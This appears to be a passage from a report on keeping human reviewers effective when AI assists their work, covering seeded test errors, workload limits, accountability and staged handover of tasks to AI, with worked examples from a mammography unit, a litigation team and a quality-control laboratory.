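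*A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* cites a Norwegian study in which radiologists did best when they read between 4,000 and 10,000 screening mammograms a year. Above 10,000, sensitivity tended to fall. The radiologists who read the most may differ from their colleagues in other ways, but the result is a reason not to use all the time AI saves for more readings.

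Long sessions, like long lists, may reduce performance. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, mentions a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says little is known about how performance changes over that period. Very short sessions would not suit mammograms, because reading them in uninterrupted batches has reduced recalls without reducing the number of cancers found, according to *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*. A unit should therefore keep phone calls away from readers and schedule breaks between batches.

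Setting a minimum time for each item is less useful, because people can wait without looking. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed to stop people missing rare targets, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is an error that a manager places in the workflow to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Airports have done this for years. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fictional, and the screener examines the bag again without the added image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons for doing this, which are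 to show screeners threats more often, to give them feedback and to measure their performance.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport. Screeners who caught more of the fictional threats also caught more of the real items that testers tried to smuggle through. But overall, screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fictional threats, so scores on seeded errors probably overstate how well people catch real errors. The scores are more useful for comparing groups or spotting a decline.

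#### How many seeds a manager needs

If reviewers catch 90 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 83% to 94%. If they catch nine of ten, the interval is about 60% to 98%, which is almost useless. At 120 drafts a day, with one seeded error in every 50 drafts, collecting 100 results takes about 42 working days.

Managers can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If the same reviewers corrected 45 real errors in that period, they probably faced about 50 (45 ÷ 0.9) and missed five. Given the interval above, they could have missed from three to nine. The estimate assumes the seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones.

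Judging individuals takes more seeds than judging a team. At the airport, about 100 seeds per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 seeds per screener, and 324 in the last half-year, when most screeners were catching nearly every seed. A manager whose staff catch over 90% of seeds should therefore replace the easiest ones.

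#### Seeds in radiology, law and drug inspection

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without over nine months for *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, the study of rare cancers described earlier. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Each radiologist read only seven or eight of these cases, so the study could measure the department's performance but not that of individual radiologists.

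A hospital that can't insert cases safely can use separate test sets. *Radiologist Self-training* describes Australian sets of 60 mammograms, a third of them with cancer, that give radiologists feedback at the end. These sets are easier to run but probably overestimate how well radiologists perform in practice, since radiologists in a study by Evans and colleagues missed far fewer of the same cancers when cancer was common.

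When managers plant errors in documents to test reviewers, the kinds of error they choose matter. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions. Lawyers might catch more omissions, but a firm that plants only false citations will not learn whether its reviewers notice a missing argument.

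Manufacturers of injectable drugs already have sets of defective vials for the Knapp test. They can give these to inspectors as a separate tray during a normal shift. They should never put a defective vial into a batch they intend to sell, because some inspectors will miss it.

#### Do seeds make people more attentive?

Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T that appeared in one picture out of ten. When the researchers mixed in 50 pictures that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those, students found more of the Ts in the 250 ordinary pictures. In a later experiment, added targets mostly helped people find targets of the same kind. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common.

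Becker and colleagues added one seed for every five ordinary pictures, more than a hospital could realistically use. Evans and colleagues raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, a change they thought too small to affect how radiologists search. At rates that are practical in a workplace, seeds are probably better for measuring attention than for improving it.

#### Keeping a seed away from patients, clients and batches

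The danger is that a reviewer misses a seed and the organisation then acts on it. A safe system needs several barriers:

- Each seed belongs to a fictitious patient, case or batch. Nobody changes a real medical or manufacturing record.
- Someone who doesn't review the work keeps a list of all the seeds.
- The software refuses to send, file or release a seeded item, whatever the reviewer decides.
- If a seed sits on top of a real item, as at airports, the reviewer checks the real item again without it.
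- Before any result leaves the building, somebody confirms that every seed is accounted for.

Evans and colleagues gave their seeded cases false names and numbers and blocked them from official reports, which they found hard to set up. Keeping seeds running takes less work. At 120 drafts a day, reviewing two or three seeds takes about ten minutes. Managers should tell staff in advance that they use seeds, partly because people who find out by accident may feel spied on. Seeds can also mislead staff, since a baggage screener who learns that an alarm was not a test may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

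#### Responsible but inaccurate

Feeling responsible doesn't make people accurate. Radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real than when they knew they were in an experiment, although they presumably felt more responsible for real patients. A sense of responsibility gives people a reason to use the time and authority they have, but it can't make a rare cancer easier to see. Managers should therefore judge these measures by catch rates, which seeds help them track, rather than by how responsible staff say they feel.

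### Prompt feedback on outcomes

Reviewing outcomes can reveal errors that managers didn't think to seed. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that up to half of breast cancers show something on the previous mammogram, ranging from a harmless-looking mark to an obvious tumour. European guidelines recommend reviewing these images regularly. A law firm can similarly check a brief against the other side's reply, and a drug maker can check its test results against complaints and repeat tests.

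Outcomes are a poor basis for rating an individual. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* notes that cancer is too rare to measure one doctor's performance precisely. If 30 of a radiologist's patients had cancer and the radiologist caught 24, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Hindsight also biases reviews, because a tumour is easier to see once the reviewer knows it is there. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knew about the later diagnosis. A unit can reduce this bias by mixing the old images with normal ones before anyone reviews them.

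Feedback takes staff time, and someone has to trace what happened to each patient. It can also turn into surveillance. IESE Insight's *How to preserve the meaning of work in the digital era* warns that punitive or biased measures cause distress instead of rewarding good work.

### Judging the check as well as the result

**Process accountability** means having to explain how one reached a decision, and **outcome accountability** means having to answer for how it turned out. A manager who looks only at results will reward a careless lawyer whose brief happens to contain no errors and punish a careful one who misses an error that almost anyone would have missed. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe balancing the two as a recurring dilemma for managers.

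*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, concluded that people think most carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy, asks about the process and has not revealed an opinion. This fits the flight-simulator experiment described earlier, in which students made fewer errors only when they had to justify the right part of their work.

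Later research gives less support to holding staff accountable for process alone. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), people who answered for how they reached a judgement made better judgements than those who answered for the outcome in fairly simple tasks, but not in complex ones. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a long forecasting study, people who answered for outcomes became more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. The process group shared their knowledge better, however. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group. Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but radiologists often don't, so the case for judging process is probably stronger in radiology.

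A manager could pick five signed items per person at random each month and ask how the person checked them. A lawyer might open a cited decision and point to the passage that supports the brief. At 12 minutes an item, this takes an hour of each person's time a month. This review fails if it becomes a formality, since a log of opened sources doesn't show whether anyone read them.

Accountability can also make people work defensively. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which advertising staff who had to answer for their decisions sometimes emphasised what would please their audience over what was most accurate. Similarly, a radiologist whose manager asks only about missed cancers has a reason to call back too many women. Suppose one radiologist misses four of 20 seeded cancers and wrongly flags three of 200 healthy women, while another misses two and wrongly flags 40. The second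 looks better if the manager counts only misses, but would send 20% of healthy women for tests they don't need. Counting both kinds of error removes much of this incentive. Managers who want honest answers should also avoid revealing which answer they prefer.

The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends introducing it in stages, through controlled trials, to make sure it does more good than harm.

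### Regular work without AI

Regularly working without AI keeps staff in practice and lets managers see whether their skill is declining. The colonoscopy studies described earlier disagree about how quickly skill fades and don't show how much practice would preserve it. Setting aside one session in ten for unaided work is therefore a guess, which managers should adjust if unaided results decline.

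Practice without AI can put patients at risk. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI than without it, so a unit that switches the AI off for a day may find fewer. It is safer to use old cases, or to have the radiologist record an unaided opinion on a real patient and let the AI check it afterwards. Radiologists who always give their opinion first already get this practice.

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that an AI alert at the top of the worklist gives away the answer before a trainee has looked at the scan. A hospital can still move the urgent scan up the list but hide the reason from the trainee until they have read the scan. A senior radiologist can read it immediately so that the patient doesn't wait.

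### Authority to stop or overrule

Someone who can't reject the AI's output has little reason to examine it. Managers should state in writing who may overrule an output or stop the system, and should not count any resulting delay against that person's targets. *How to preserve the meaning of work in the digital era* also recommends letting staff decide how they fit AI into their own work, which gives them some control before anything goes wrong.

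People with the authority to overrule AI sometimes reject correct advice. In the experiment in which AI read mammograms first, the AI had flagged 13 of the 45 cancers that radiologists missed. Knowing that the first reader was an AI made little apparent difference, since radiologists knew in seven of the 13 cases and didn't in the other six. A hospital can let a radiologist reject any flag but send the rejected flags with the highest scores to a colleague.

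The right to stop work is worthless if staff are afraid to use it. A manager can test whether they will use it with a drill, for instance by giving a team a practice batch with an obvious fault and a tight deadline. If people see the fault but don't stop, the problem is the pressure they are under.

### Handing work to AI in stages

An organisation shouldn't stop checking an AI because the first few weeks went well. A safer handover has three stages:

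1. The AI runs unseen while people do all the work, so that the organisation can compare their results.
2. People use the AI but check every output.
3. People check doubtful outputs and a random sample of the rest.

The draft Annex 22 requires an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so in the first stage a drug maker also has to measure how well its staff perform before it can approve the model. Under the draft, companies should also monitor incoming data for changes and consider retesting after any change to the model or the process around it.

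Moving to the third stage takes more evidence than many managers expect. In one of Lijo's examples, checking every draft stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% contain an error. A team has to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

Before an organisation reduces checking, it should write a rule for when to return to full checking, while nobody has an interest in bending it. For example, the rule could be to return if a sample of 200 outputs contains two or more serious errors. If the true error rate is 0.2%, 6% of samples would trigger the rule. If the rate rises to 2%, 91% would. The organisation can only follow the rule if it still employs people who can do the checking.

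### Which measures researchers have tested

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Seeded errors, to measure catch rates | Tested at an airport and in one hospital |
| Seeded errors, to improve attention | Tested on students with simple pictures |
| Process and outcome accountability | Tested, mostly outside these professions, with mixed results |
| Own judgement first | Tested, but weak protection against wrong advice |
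| One named owner | Supported by an observational study of alerts |
| Reserved time | Supported by observational studies of workload |
| Prompt feedback | Recommended by guidelines, but its effect on checking AI is uncertain |
| Regular work without AI | Plausible |
| Authority to stop | Plausible |
| Staged handover | Plausible, with sound statistics behind it |

Managers can test whether a plausible measure works. A hospital, for example, can introduce it for a randomly chosen half of its staff and compare the share of deliberately planted errors that each half catches. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 90% takes about 200 planted errors per group.

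### A mammography unit

Suppose a unit screens 20,000 women a year and has four radiologists. If two radiologists read every examination, each does 10,000 readings a year. If software sends only the most suspicious tenth to a second reader, the total falls from 40,000 readings to 22,000. Two radiologists could do this, but at 11,000 readings each they would pass the level at which sensitivity fell in Norway. Three can read about 7,300 each, while the four take turns doing biopsies, reviewing missed cancers and preparing seeds.

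The first reader records an opinion before seeing the AI's score and marks. Readers in MASAI saw the score from the start, so the unit can't assume it will find as many extra cancers as the trial did. One radiologist is responsible for each woman's result, and the head of the unit takes written responsibility for the software's threshold.

The unit inserts 200 seeded examinations a year, half of them with cancer, and reports the catch rate for the whole team. It also tracks the share of women the software sends to a second reader each week. With 400 women a week, this share should be between about 7% and 13%. If it falls outside that range two weeks in a row, two radiologists read every examination until somebody finds the cause. The unit also reviews cancers found later, but these appear too slowly to give an early warning.

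### A litigation team

A legal team has a week to file a brief with 40 citations. A named partner is responsible for the filing and has a deputy. Before anyone prompts the AI, an associate writes down the arguments the case depends on. The partner reserves ten minutes of the associate's time to read each cited decision, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in total. A second lawyer, who hasn't seen the draft, spends an hour listing the arguments the other side will make, then checks whether the brief answers them.

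Either of them can stop the filing. If time runs out, the team asks the court for an extension or removes any unchecked citations and the claims that depend on them.

Four times a year, each lawyer reviews a copy of an old brief with ten planted errors, including two omissions. The copy has a false case name and is kept out of the filing system. In document review, the team can put documents it has already classified back into the queue and remove the duplicates before handing anything over. The team should use only documents from the same case, because other clients' papers are confidential.

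A legal team that drafts 30 briefs a year with AI should probably never stop checking every citation. To be 95% confident that fewer than one brief in 20 contains a false citation, the team would need to check 59 briefs in a row without finding one. That would take about two years, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then.

### A quality-control laboratory

Suppose a laboratory checks 300 culture plates a day for microbes grown from samples of the factory's air, water and surfaces. It wants a camera system with a fixed classifier to pass the plates that show no growth.

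For the first seven weeks, analysts and the camera read every plate without seeing each other's results. The laboratory adds three seeded plates a day with known growth of a harmless microbe, which gives it about 100 results for each. Next, analysts record their own reading before they see the camera's. If the camera does at least as well as the analysts for each type of growth, it starts to pass clear plates by itself. Analysts then read the plates it flags and, partly to stay in practice, a random 30 of those it passes each day.

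Seeded plates stay sealed and carry sample numbers that the laboratory's software won't link to any real batch. A technician counts them in and out. Each analyst signs for the plates they read, and a named member of the quality unit signs for the camera's settings. Any analyst can put a batch on hold without asking a manager.

If analysts find growth on two or more plates in a sample of 200 that the camera passed, the laboratory goes back to reading every plate and reviews the batches it has released since the last clean sample. It must therefore keep enough trained analysts to read all 300 plates at a day's notice.
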